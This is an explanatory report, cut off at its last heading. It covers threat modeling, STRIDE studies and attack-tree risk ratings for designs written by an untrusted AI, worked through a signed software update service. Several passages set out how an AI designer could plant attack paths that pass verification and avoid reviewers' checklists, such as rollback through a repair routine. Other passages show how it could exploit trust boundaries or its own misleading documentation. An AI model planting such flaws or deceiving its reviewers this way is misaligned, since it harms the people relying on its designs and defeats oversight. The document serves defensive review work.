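# Threat modeling and attack trees for designs proposed by an untrusted AI

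## Reviewing a design whose author is not trusted

Threat modeling is the systematic listing of threats to a design, usually before anyone builds it. A threat is a way someone could make the system do harm. Analysts often use two kinds of diagram to turn the list into a rating of the remaining risk. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into AND and OR combinations of steps. An attack graph, usually generated by a program, traces how an attacker could chain vulnerabilities through a network.

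Engineers who reviewed their colleagues' work developed these methods, but AI systems now write designs too. Suppose a company asks an AI system to design infrastructure. A checker, human or automatic, confirms that the proposal meets its written specification. Analysts (the people, or the AI, who review the design for threats) must then rate what could still go wrong. The company knows how the design behaves on the points in the specification, but not why the AI chose it over others that would have passed the same check. The company's staff may also be less skilled at this kind of engineering than the AI.

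An untrusted designer is a human or AI author of a proposed design whose intentions the reviewers cannot confirm. The term does not mean that anyone has found evidence of malice. An unvetted contractor is untrusted, for example, though most are presumably honest. Rating the design is difficult because the rating must hold whether or not the designer is honest.

### The four questions, residual risk and pass-fail verification

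The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modeling as analysing representations of a system to bring out security and privacy concerns. Most of the work follows four questions. The team first asks "What are we building?" and answers by drawing the system, often as a data-flow diagram that shows its processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the flows between them. It then asks what can go wrong and lists the threats. Next, it asks what to do about each threat, and decides whether to mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Finally, it asks whether it has done a good job.

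Adam Shostack, a consultant who developed the four questions between 2006 and 2014, words the first one as "What are we working on?" He avoids the word "building" because it suggests that a team must analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change (*Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack, 2024). This is sensible advice for a team revising its own product, but it suits an untrusted designer's proposal badly, because the whole proposal is new to the reviewers and harm may come from the way two innocent-looking parts combine. Shostack mentions such "compositional threats" in a footnote, and warns that as a team looks at more of a system, it can act on a smaller proportion of its findings.

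*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes twenty projects that Toreon, a firm specialising in the method, carried out for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. A typical project involved about ten people, including software architects, developers and business owners, and took the threat modeling experts 69 hours on average. In one project, the experts spent 21 of their 45 hours in meetings with these stakeholders. The group drafted the first diagram of the system in such a meeting, usually on a whiteboard, and an expert working alone later looked for parts the group had overlooked. The experts' initial understanding of the system therefore came largely from what the people responsible for it told them.

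NIST's *residual risk*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives three definitions, which all amount to the risk that remains once security measures or other responses are in place. That includes harm by routes that nobody listed. A rating computed from a team's list of threats leaves out such harm unless the analysts add an allowance for the unknown, so it matches the residual risk only when the list is complete or the allowance happens to be right. The fourth question is where a team can find out whether either is true. Yet in 2020 Yskout and colleagues still counted validated measures of a threat model's quality among the field's open problems, and they said that threat modeling depends on the experience of whoever does it.

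Pass-fail verification checks whether a design meets a stated specification, but not whether the specification is missing anything. The check can be very strong. If the designer supplies a mathematical proof and a simple, reliable program checks every step, the proof's validity does not depend on the designer's motives. But a specification for a door might require only that the bolt move solely for a valid key card, and a door could meet it with its hinge pins on the street side, where an intruder could remove them. Threat modeling is meant to find omissions like this.

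### Threats to an AI system and threats in a design that an AI wrote

Most current writing on threat modeling and AI is about protecting products that contain an AI model, not about reviewing designs that an AI proposed. In its guidance, Microsoft names three characteristics that distinguish these products from older software. First, the same input can produce different outputs. Second, a model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, so a sentence in a web page or an email may act as a command (prompt injection). Third, a model with tools and memory can carry one error through many components. The remedies that follow from these characteristics are to separate instructions from outside content, give the model as little access as it needs, and require human approval for irreversible actions.

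A design that an AI wrote may have none of these traits. The finished system can be ordinary software that contains no model, so prompt injection would not apply to it. The AI influenced the system earlier, when it decided which components to include and how they should communicate. Microsoft recommends that analysts begin studying misuse by asking who the adversary is and what they want. For an AI-written design, the adversary may be the AI that wrote it.

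The two problems can overlap when an AI reads a poisoned web page while working on a design. The AI could write an outsider's attack into the design without intending to, and the reviewers would be in much the same position as if the AI had meant to.

Microsoft warns against ranking threats by impact multiplied by likelihood, since a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. The warning also applies to deliberate flaws, but for a different reason. An attacker who knows about the flaw can choose when to trigger it, so its past frequency, which may well be zero, is a poor guide to its likelihood.

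### What an untrusted designer changes

Ordinary threat modeling assumes that the designer wants flaws to be found. The Threat Modeling Manifesto values people and collaboration over processes and tools, and a culture of "finding and fixing design issues" over compliance with a checklist. Shostack holds that each team is best placed to deal with threats to the parts it is working on. Both positions are reasonable if flaws are accidental. An honest designer can point to the component she finished in a hurry, and her explanation of an odd choice is usually the quickest way to understand it. Analysts have to treat an untrusted designer's explanations and diagrams as claims to be checked.

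SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for protecting software on its way from author to user. The first threat listed in the working draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* is a producer who intends to harm the software's users. The draft says that SLSA's controls cannot directly mitigate this threat. Users need some other basis for trust, such as a large community that reads the code, or a producer with a legal or reputational stake in behaving well. The draft calls deciding whether to trust a producer "a judgement call with no straightforward answer". It also lists a "bugdoor", a malicious change that looks benign to a reviewer, as a threat that SLSA does not currently address.

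Community review and legal or reputational pressure give little reason to trust a new design from an AI. No community has read the design yet, and the pressure falls on the company that trained the AI, which may know no more about a flaw than the reviewers do.

An attack path is a sequence of steps that takes an attacker to a harmful goal, and a planted path is one that the designer put or left in the design on purpose. Engineers tend to make mistakes in familiar places, and checklists record past mistakes, so a checklist has a fair chance of catching an accidental path. A designer who has read the checklist can plant a path that avoids everything on it, without inserting anything that looks like a back door. Because a specification leaves many decisions free, many designs may satisfy it, and the designer can choose one whose attack path the analysts are unlikely to list. Its absence from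 their list is then much less accidental than the rating assumes. If the analysts do find the path, it will probably look like a mistake, and they will learn nothing about the designer's intentions.

The designer works under constraints too. An attack path planted in the design has to pass the check, still work after other people build the system, and go unnoticed by analysts whose habits the designer can only estimate.

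How well the analysts can anticipate the designer's choice depends partly on relative ability. Vingean unpredictability, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the principle that one cannot predict the exact moves of an agent more capable than oneself in a domain, even if one can predict that it will succeed. The usual example is the chess computer Deep Blue. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out that anyone who could foresee Deep Blue's every move could play just as well. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves, though they could still expect it to win. The article *Vingean uncertainty* adds an imaginary rival, RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from an observer's own probabilities for Deep Blue's next move. The observer then assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves but expects different results,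 because a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue is probably a good move the observer missed. The principle does not hold in domains simple and closed enough for people to know perfect play, such as tic-tac-toe on paper.

Analysts reviewing a design see the entire proposal before they approve it, so they have to recognise what it makes possible rather than predict it, as they would a chess move. This may or may not be easier. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates the bad case with an air conditioner: people of the eleventh century, shown a sketch of one, would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because they lacked the physics that makes it work. A design could contain a step of that kind. According to the same article, an AI need not be more capable overall to surprise its reviewers, since it can find unforeseen strategies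 by searching a part of the space that people handle badly, even while it remains the weaker engineer. Evidence from actual reviews is a better guide than the chess analogy to whether weaker analysts can cope anyway.

The article *rich domain* recommends flagging every point where a safety argument relies on the agent having few options. Every data-flow diagram relies on this assumption, because whoever draws it decides what to leave out.

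### An update service proposed by an AI

A software update service is a convenient example because its design fits on one page and a successful attack on it can reach every machine it serves. Suppose an AI proposes one with five components. A build server compiles source code into a package and sends it to a signing service. The signing service holds a private cryptographic key and returns a signature that only the holder of that key could feasibly produce. A distribution server stores the package with its signature. Client machines ask the distribution server for updates, check the signature against the matching public key, and install the package if the signature is valid. A log records each build, signature and release.

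The one property the checker has verified is that clients install only correctly signed packages. That is, if a client installs a package *p*, then it has received a signature *s* for which Verify(*k*, *p*, *s*) is true, where *k* is the service's public key. Even if the proof is sound and the builders follow the design exactly, the property does not require clients to install anything, so it would still hold if the distribution server withheld an urgent security fix from everyone. The 1.0 edition of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* lists the threat of a package registry that stops serving a package, but puts it out of scope.

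Other published attacks also leave the property true, including several from the *Security* page published by the project behind The Update Framework (TUF), a widely known design for update systems.

| Component | An attack that leaves the verified property true | Where described |
|---|---|---|
| Build server | The attacker puts a malicious file into the build cache, and a later, honest build picks it up | SLSA |
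| Signing service | The attacker obtains the private key and signs a package of their own | TUF |
| Distribution server | The attacker offers an old, correctly signed package with a known flaw | TUF |
| Client machines | The attacker answers a download request with endless data until the disk is full | TUF |
| Log | The attacker forges the recorded author or time of a change | SLSA |

Under TUF's definition, an update system is secure if it learns of the latest updates in good time, the files it downloads are the correct ones, and checking for or downloading them causes no harm. The verified property covers only part of the second condition. TUF's notion of trust is also limited, because trusting a downloaded file means assuming that it came from a party "without malicious designs".

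Every row of the table depends on choices that the AI made. It decided which inputs the build server compares before reusing a cached file, how the signing service checks that a request is genuine, how a client tells a new package from an old one, and who can write to the log. Each decision has several defensible answers, and a bad one can still satisfy the verified property. Competent analysts will look for all five attacks because the lists are public, but an untrusted designer could have read the same lists and would have reason to keep those five routes closed and plant a path somewhere else.

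## STRIDE: what analysts find and miss

STRIDE, an acronym for six types of threat, is the best known of the checklists that an untrusted designer could read before planning an attack path. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in 1999, and Yskout and colleagues credit it with starting systematic threat modeling. It is also one of the few threat modeling methods for which researchers have counted the threats people find and overlook.

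### The procedure

Analysts first draw a data-flow diagram of the system and, as they draw, write down their security assumptions, such as whether users have to log in and whether an attacker could listen in on the network. They then use a fixed table to decide which types of threat to consider for each element of the diagram. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) matches the types to the elements as follows.

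| Type of threat | What the attacker does | Outside party | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passes for another user or program | yes | yes | | |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | | yes | yes | yes |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | yes | yes | | |
| Information disclosure | Obtains private information | | yes | yes | yes |
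| Denial of service | Makes a resource unavailable to its users | | yes | yes | yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains access reserved for others | | yes | | |

Some versions of the table also apply repudiation to data stores. This matters when the store is a log, since anyone who can alter the log can deny what they did.

For every pair of element and threat type, analysts go through a checklist of example threats. Each checklist is a tree that starts from a general threat, such as tampering with a data flow, and branches into more specific ways of carrying it out. Michael Howard and Steve Lipner's book documenting STRIDE contains twelve of these trees. Analysts skip the branches that their assumptions rule out, such as threats that exploit weak encryption when they have assumed that the connection is unencrypted. Finally, they write up each threat they consider real as a short scenario,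 often with a measure that would prevent or reveal it.

The diagram of the update service is small. It has one outside party (the developers who submit source code), four processes (the build server, signing service, distribution server and client machines), one data store (the log) and about nine data flows connecting them. If repudiation applies to the log, the analysts have 57 pairs of element and threat category to examine: 2 for the developers, 24 for the processes, 4 for the log and 27 for the flows. Each pair has its own checklist, with as many as 16 entries for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service.

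Analysts keep the work manageable through "reduction", which means analysing a group of similar elements once. Three components of the update service write to the log, so the analysts may study one of these flows and apply the result to the other two. This is safe only if the three flows are alike. An untrusted designer could secure two of them and leave the third open, and analysts who had studied a secure one would probably miss the difference.

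### A rollback attack on a signed package

One of the 57 pairs covers tampering with the flow that carries packages from the distribution server to the client machines. An analyst notes that clients check a signature on every package, so they would reject an altered one. She marks tampering as dealt with, which is correct for altered packages, the threat she has in mind.

Suppose, though, that version 8 of the company's software has a flaw that lets a stranger take over the machine, and that version 9 fixes it. An attacker who controls the distribution server has kept a copy of version 8 (*p*₈) and its signature (*s*₈). When a client running version 9 asks for updates, the attacker sends it both files. Verify(*k*, *p*₈, *s*₈) is true, because the company did sign version 8 and the signature has no expiry date. The client replaces version 9 with version 8, and the attacker uses the flaw to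 take over the machine. The TUF project calls this a rollback attack. The attacker has not altered a package or forged a signature, and the property that the checker verified holds throughout.

An analyst could file this attack under tampering, because the attacker changes what the client receives. It would also fit under spoofing, because the attacker poses as an honest server, or under elevation of privilege, because the attacker ends up in control of the machine. "Packages are signed" looks like an adequate answer under all three headings. To find the attack, the analyst has to recognize that a valid signature proves that someone with the key approved the package at some time, but not that the package is the newest.

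The usual remedy is to put a version number in the signed data and have each client refuse any package with a lower number than the highest it has seen. An untrusted designer could include this check and still leave clients open to rollback. For instance, the design might include a repair routine for machines that fail to start, and that routine might delete the stored version number along with other settings. An attacker who can trigger a repair can then send version 8 as before. Analysts who had rollback on their list would find the version check and again mark the threat as handled.

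### Listing a category and finding the path

Analysts can therefore tick every category while an attack path stays open. The categories are only types of harm, and anyone who has read the table can list them. Every step of an attack path depends on some detail of the design, so finding a path requires working out what an attacker would do first, what that would make possible, and so on.

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed two teams of professionals at an automotive company analysing the same documents. The system was an update service that lets a driver or technician download new software to a phone and pass it to a truck's control units through a wireless dongle. The team that used ordinary STRIDE listed 27 threats, but for 15 of them the researchers could find no attack scenario and no specific vulnerability, either in the team's report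 or in recordings of its meetings. One entry read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The team had agreed that someone could hack the phone without discussing how. The other team recorded what data an attacker could collect from the phone app and what access that data would give.

The second team also found five threats that the first had passed over, four of them high-priority. For one of these, the first team had written "Repudiation is not a problem".

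The researchers scored the 15 vague entries in two ways. In 2019 they excluded them as impossible to assess, which gave the first team a precision (the share of its reported threats that were real) of 1. In a longer 2021 paper with the same main title, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues counted them as incorrect, and the precision of the same report fell to 0.4. Neither choice is obviously wrong. "The phone can be hacked" is presumably true, but it doesn't give enough information to prevent the attack. A company might respond by requiring a screen lock, which would be useless if the real attack used the app's stored credentials. If an analyst then lowered the residual risk rating because the team had "covered" phone security, the rating would be too low.

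### What ten teams of students found

Scandariato and colleagues measured what 57 students reported and what they missed, over three years of a university course. The students were in the last year of a master's degree in computer science. The main study covers the first two of those years, with 41 students in ten teams. They analysed a system that a news publisher would use to produce digital editions, deliver them to subscribers and sell advertising. They had about 50 pages of documentation for the system, which had no security mechanisms yet. Seven of the teams followed their teachers' advice to analyse only part of it.

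The students had more training in threat modeling than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had received at most two hours, according to a report that Scandariato and colleagues cite. The students attended three lectures of two and a half hours each and a four-hour supervised lab session, then had about ten days to finish the work at home. Teams spent an average of 25.1 person-hours each. About half of the students' course grade depended on such projects.

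To score the reports, two of the researchers first decided which threats in Howard and Lipner's trees applied to the system. They then assessed the reports separately, and disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed. They used two standard measures:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of correct threats that a team reported, FP the number of incorrect ones, and FN the number of applicable threats that it overlooked. Recall is thus the share of applicable threats that the team found. On average, a team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38.7. Mean precision was 0.81, so most of the threats in a typical report were correct, but mean recall was only 0.36, so about two thirds of the known threats were missing.

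One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The most successful team drew the smallest diagram and also reported the most incorrect threats (15), so it may just have been more willing to write things down. That team and one other strong team raise the average recall. The median, calculated from each team's published counts, is only about 0.26. Neither the hours a team worked nor the size of its diagram predicted how many correct threats it found, so a company that commissioned a single analysis would have had trouble telling whether it had hired the best team or the worst.

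The teams themselves may not have realised how many threats they had missed. Scandariato and colleagues had this impression, and conversations at the final exams confirmed it, although their questionnaire had no direct question about it. In the questionnaire, students rated the first two steps of STRIDE as easy and the last two as of normal difficulty. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them (the rank correlation was 0.81), perhaps because they had a better idea of what the task involved. These results suggest that a team's own confidence is a poor way to answer the last of threat modeling's four questions, which is whether the team has done a good job.

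In measuring recall, Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as overlooked only if it appeared in the trees, applied to the system and was missing from the report. Missing an attack path outside the trees therefore could not lower a team's recall, however much harm the path would do. Reporting such a path might even have lowered the team's precision, since the researchers accepted a threat as correct only if they could clearly relate it to an entry in a tree. A recall of 0.36 means that the students failed to use almost two thirds of the relevant entries, even though they had the trees in front of them. It does not estimate their chance of finding a path that an untrusted designer had deliberately kept outside the trees, and there is no obvious reason to expect that chance to be higher.

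Scandariato and colleagues looked at information disclosure and denial of service, where teams missed the most threats, and found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. The students seemed overwhelmed by the number of entries. For an honest design, a second team will therefore probably catch some of what the first one missed. If two teams worked independently and each had a 36% chance of finding any given threat, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.64², or about 59%. This calculation would badly overstate the chance of finding a path planted to avoid the usual checklists, because if the first team misses it, the second is likely to miss it too.

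In the third year, 16 students in four teams first added login and access controls to the publishing system and then analysed the result. Their diagrams averaged 47.25 elements, compared with 14.3 before, and they spent a mean of 73.75 hours on the task. Precision was 0.76, but recall was only 0.31 despite the greater effort and more finished design. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, and only one researcher scored their reports.

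The third year also produced some evidence in STRIDE's favour, because the teams wrote security requirements before and after using it. Beforehand, all of them assumed that some form of login existed, even though the assignment explicitly required them to address it. Afterwards, they considered how the system should prove its identity to customers, protected passwords sent over the network, and put time limits on sessions. There was no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the problem. Still, STRIDE seems to have drawn the students' attention to questions they would otherwise have skipped.

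### Professionals and familiar systems

One objection is that professionals would do better than students, and that people who know a system well would see threats that newcomers miss. Scandariato and colleagues reply that students have performed comparably to professionals in some other software engineering tasks, but they accept that using students is the main obstacle to generalising their results. Later research only partly resolves this objection.

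Precision, at least, depends heavily on the conditions of the test. Tuma and Scandariato tested two variants of STRIDE in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018). Analysts consider each component in isolation in one variant, and pairs of interacting components in the other. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the test in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) with 45 students, who worked in pairs for about two hours on a home monitoring system. Mean precision was 0.40 for single components and 0.43 for interacting ones. In the original experiment, where 110 students worked in larger teams for about four hours, mean precision was 0.62 and 0.58, respectively.

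Two teams in the replication found no correct threats, and another reported 70, of which 7 were correct. The results were this low partly because Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as wrong if the students left out its description or their assumptions. The students' grades also did not depend on how well they did. The precision of 0.81 that Scandariato and colleagues measured probably reflects training, time and incentives that many real reviews lack.

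Mbaka and Tuma found no significant difference between the variants in precision or in correct threats per hour. They did not measure recall, so their study does not show whether looking at pairs of components uncovers more harmful combinations of innocent-looking parts, which would be useful to know for an untrusted design. Such combinations can also involve more than two parts. The rollback path through the repair routine, for example, involves the distribution server, the client's installer, the stored version number and whatever triggers a repair.

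The 2021 paper by Tuma and colleagues comes closest to ordinary professional practice. It covers the truck company and a second firm that develops self-driving technology, with 15 participants in all. At each firm, one team used STRIDE and the other used eSTRIDE, a variant that some of the researchers had devised. Analysts using eSTRIDE first rank the system's assets, then concentrate on the parts that handle the most valuable ones.

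| Company | Correct threats, STRIDE team | Correct threats, eSTRIDE team | Found by both | High-priority, STRIDE team | High-priority, eSTRIDE team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck maker | 12 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Self-driving firm | 40 | 32 | 14 | 6 | 15 |

Tuma and colleagues did not measure recall, but the overlap between the teams' findings allows a rough estimate. If the teams worked independently and all threats were equally easy to find, the share of one team's threats that the other also found would estimate the other team's recall. At the truck maker, the STRIDE team found 6 of the eSTRIDE team's 13 threats (46%), and the eSTRIDE team found 6 of the STRIDE team's 12 (50%). At the self-driving firm, the shares were 44% and 35%. These figures are not far from the students' recall of 0.36, but the calculation is crude. Obvious threats turn up on both lists, which raises the estimates,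 while eSTRIDE teams skip low-priority threats on purpose, which lowers them. A planted path also violates the assumption that all threats are equally easy to find.

These professionals' level of expertise is unclear. Six of the seven participants at the truck maker described themselves as trained or expert in security, but five said they had never taken part in a threat analysis session. The participants at the self-driving firm knew their system thoroughly but had little background in security. They found about twice as many correct threats per hour as those at the truck maker, but only 29% of those threats were high-priority, compared with 48% at the truck maker. Knowledge of the system and knowledge of security seem to help in different ways, although comparing two companies with different systems isn't enough to establish this. Reviewers of an untrusted AI's design could bring in security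 experts, but the AI might be the only one with a thorough knowledge of the system.

Some of what the better-trained teams did well would be risky with an untrusted designer. At the truck maker, they discussed whether each attack was feasible and discarded many threats inside the system's trust boundary, the line on a data-flow diagram that separates trusted parts from the rest. Discarding those threats saves time when colleagues have built the parts inside. But when an untrusted designer has proposed the whole system, it has also chosen where to draw the boundary, so analysts can't rely on that boundary to rule out threats.

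A designer could also easily anticipate what eSTRIDE focuses on. In the truck example, the software's integrity was a high priority, but its confidentiality and availability were low priorities, so the method let analysts skip information disclosure and denial of service. A designer who expected this could begin an attack path with a leak, such as a status page that reveals which machines still run version 8.

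### Assumptions that exclude threats

Analysts can also miss an attack path by assuming, before they reach the checklists, that it can't occur. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models, 91 made by students and 5 by experts. All the models covered the same system, an online service that delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. The students had worked on the system in an intensive course project, and 98% of participants said they knew it well enough for the task, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain much of what they did.

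Participants used about 59% of the assumptions to exclude threats from further analysis. The share was higher among the experts, at 28 of 38, but five experts are too few for a reliable comparison. A typical example was "Encryption keys are stored safely", which removes every threat that begins with a stolen key. About 40% of all the assumptions described a security function that the participant assumed was in place. Tuma and colleagues describe a similar shortcut when they explain eSTRIDE. If analysts assume that an authenticated, encrypted channel protects the link to the phone app, they can skip the threat of someone impersonating the download process to distribute malicious updates.

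Van Landuyt and Joosen judged 39 of the 602 student assumptions implausible, and 23 of the 91 students had made at least one of these. One student assumed that delivery reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports showed who had received and read a document. Students stated which threats were affected for only about 30% of the assumptions. If one of the others later turned out to be false, it would be hard to tell which threats to put back on the list. Fewer than a tenth of the assumptions mentioned an attacker's goals or abilities, and only about an eighth concerned trust in another party.

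The exercise left out denial of service and elevation of privilege, and its time limit of two and a half hours may have encouraged participants to exclude more than they otherwise would. But Van Landuyt and Joosen could count only the assumptions that people wrote down. Probably no one would write down the belief that a validly signed package must be current, because an analyst who noticed that assumption would already be close to discovering the rollback attack.

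Many of the analysts' assumptions will come from the untrusted designer's own documentation. Suppose the AI writes in its description of the update service that the private key never leaves the signing service. The analysts copy this into their list of assumptions and drop the threats that involve a stolen key. The statement might be false, or it might be true in normal operation but false during a backup, in which case the AI would not have told an outright lie.

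Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend that analysts record which threats each assumption excludes, and that they model attackers and trust explicitly. They suggest that a company could then work out which threats would return if a party it trusted misbehaved. Reviewers could treat the designer as such a party, remove every assumption that rests only on the designer's word, and analyse the threats that return. This would recover threats that someone had considered and dismissed, but not those that nobody had thought of.

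## Attack trees: computing a risk rating and what one missing path does to it

A checklist such as STRIDE gives a company a list of threats but no overall measure of risk. Analysts can calculate one with an attack tree by estimating each step toward the attacker's goal and combining the estimates into a single figure for the design. The calculation is easy when the steps are independent, and computer scientists have worked out methods for most of the harder cases. However, the figure covers only the attacks that someone included in the tree.

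### From fault trees to attack trees

Attack trees descend from fault trees, which engineers at Bell Laboratories developed in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a loss of coolant, and works backwards through the component failures and human errors that could cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that an early risk calculation for the Apollo programme gave astronauts an unacceptably low chance of reaching the Moon and returning. Because of this result, NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted these methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981.

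The basic events in an attack tree are an adversary's deliberate actions. Schneier, a cryptographer, applied for a patent on the idea in December 1996. According to *Attack Tree Origins*, a page from Amenaza, which sells attack tree software, he also wrote an early paper on secure engineering with two employees of the US National Security Agency and a researcher from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The method became widely known through his talks and his 1999 magazine article, *Attack Trees*.

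The article's first example is a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it improperly so that it is easy to open later. Any one of these is enough, so they sit under an OR gate. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which has two steps under an AND gate because the attacker must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination in it. Schneier then gives each step an illustrative value of possible or impossible, which leaves two possible attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. He marks improper installation as impossible, which is reasonable if the owner trusts the installer, but someone reviewing an untrusted designer's proposal would want to look at that branch first.

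Later versions of the method add a sequential AND gate, whose steps must all succeed in a fixed order. The rollback attack through the update service's repair routine needs one, because the attacker must trigger the repair before sending version 8. Fault trees already had an equivalent gate, though engineers seldom need it, according to the *Fault Tree Handbook*.

Schneier did not define exactly what an attack tree means, and Mantel and Probst (2019) report that researchers criticised the resulting ambiguity. Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* defines an attack as a collection of basic steps that together achieve the goal, and a tree as representing a set of attacks, called an attack suite. An OR gate collects all the attacks from its branches. An AND gate merges one attack from each branch, in every possible combination. Two trees are equivalent if they yield the same attacks,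 even if they look different.

Equivalent trees should also receive the same rating, and Mauw and Oostdijk found the condition under which they do: the rule for AND must distribute over the rule for OR. Cost satisfies it. If an attacker needs step *x* and then either *y* or *z*, the cheapest total is the same whether one adds *x* to the cheaper of the two or compares the two complete sums:

*x* + min(*y*, *z*) = min(*x* + *y*, *x* + *z*)

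The cost of defending against every attack does not satisfy this condition, because it can change with how someone draws the tree even when the attacks are the same. Suppose an attacker must get past a review and also break into a server, which has two ways in. Improving the review would cost $10,000, and closing each way in would cost $8,000. To stop one attack, the company blocks whichever step is cheapest to block, and to stop several it adds up the costs. A tree with both ways in under one OR gate gives min(10,000, 8,000 + 8,000), or $10,000. A tree that lists the two complete attacks separately gives min(10,000, 8,000) twice, or $16,000.

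### Rating the update service

Suppose the analysts of the update service find three ways for an attacker to take over client machines, and estimate the following costs and chances of success.

| Step | Cost | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the signing key | $500,000 | 0.02 |
| Corrupt the build server | $80,000 | 0.2 |
| Escape the build review | $40,000 | 0.3 |
| Replay an old version | $30,000 | 0.1 |

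The attacker has to corrupt the build server and also escape the review, so the tree is

OR(steal key, AND(corrupt server, escape review), replay).

The analysts work from the bottom of the tree to the top and apply a rule at each gate. The probability rules below assume that the steps are independent.

| Measure | Rule at an AND gate | Rule at an OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | Add the costs | Take the lowest |
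| Probability of the likeliest attack | Multiply | Take the highest |
| Probability that at least one attack succeeds | Multiply | 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)… |

The build branch costs 80,000 + 40,000 = $120,000 and succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The minimum cost for the whole tree is then min(500,000, 120,000, 30,000) = $30,000. The likeliest attack is replay, at 0.1. If the attacker tries everything, the probability that at least one attack works is

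1 − (0.98 × 0.94 × 0.9) ≈ 0.17.

Most people would call the last row of the table "the risk", but it describes a different attacker from the first row. An attacker who tries everything spends $650,000, while one who spends the minimum of $30,000 succeeds only one time in ten. Jürgenson and Willemson combine several such quantities to calculate an attacker's exact expected outcome, but the computation grows exponentially.

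If the company fixes replay completely with a version check, the minimum cost rises to $120,000 and the probability falls to 1 − (0.98 × 0.94), or about 0.079. By this calculation, the fix quadruples the minimum cost of an attack and more than halves the risk.

An untrusted designer could make these figures wrong without hiding any step. The *Fault Tree Handbook* explains that when one event changes the chance of another, an AND gate needs the probability of the second event given that the first has occurred. Suppose the build review relies on a report that the build server produces. An attacker who has corrupted the server can then write the report, so the chance of escaping review might be 0.9 instead of 0.3. The build branch would succeed with probability 0.18, and the risk after the replay fix would be about 0.20. The tree includes every step, but the analysts estimated the 0.3 for an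 attacker who does not control the server.

### Steps that several branches share

The rules above also assume that each step appears in only one place. Suppose that one administrator's account controls both the build server and the build review, and that taking it over costs $70,000 and succeeds with probability 0.05. The build branch becomes

AND(OR(corrupt server, take account), OR(escape review, take account)).

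An attacker who has the account needs nothing else, so the true minimum cost is $70,000. The gate-by-gate method gives $110,000 because the AND gate adds the cheapest option at the first OR gate, the account at $70,000, to the cheapest at the second, escaping the review at $40,000. The attacker succeeds either by taking the account or, failing that, by completing both other steps, so the true probability of success is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.107. The gate-by-gate method gives 0.24 × 0.335, or about 0.080.

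The method fails when more than one gate depends on the same step, because the calculation at each gate uses only the steps below that gate. Mauw and Oostdijk's definition counts a shared step every time it appears. This is correct if the attacker has to repeat the step, such as by paying a second bribe, but an attacker needs to take over an account only once. Repeated counting can only make the computed minimum cost too high. For probability, sharing under an AND gate makes the computed risk too low, and sharing under an OR gate makes it too high.

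*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) solves the problem with binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the steps, in a fixed order, that end in success or failure. For the build branch, the first question is whether the attacker has taken the account. If so, the attack succeeds. If not, the next question is whether the attacker has corrupted the server, and if so, the last is whether they have escaped the review. The attack then succeeds only if both answers are yes. Each step appears at most once on any route through the chart, so nothing is counted twice.

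The analysts again work from the bottom. At each question, the minimum cost is the lower of the cost of continuing after a "no" and the cost of the step plus the remaining cost after a "yes". Failure has infinite cost. The review question therefore comes to $40,000, the server question to $120,000, and the account question to min($120,000, $70,000) = $70,000, which is correct. A similar procedure that weights the "yes" and "no" continuations by their probabilities gives 0.107.

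The number of questions in the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, even if the tree has only AND and OR gates. Any method that was fast on every large tree would therefore also give a fast way to solve many other problems for which nobody has found one. In practice, the diagrams are often compact, and analysts can speed up the work by solving self-contained parts of a tree separately.

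Some measures avoid the problem. For example, the skill an attack requires is the skill needed for its hardest step, however many times that step appears. But Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues leave open how to compute ratings efficiently for trees that have both shared steps and sequential gates. A designer could presumably use such structures to make its proposal hard to rate, though having many shared components would also attract attention.

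### One path missing from the tree

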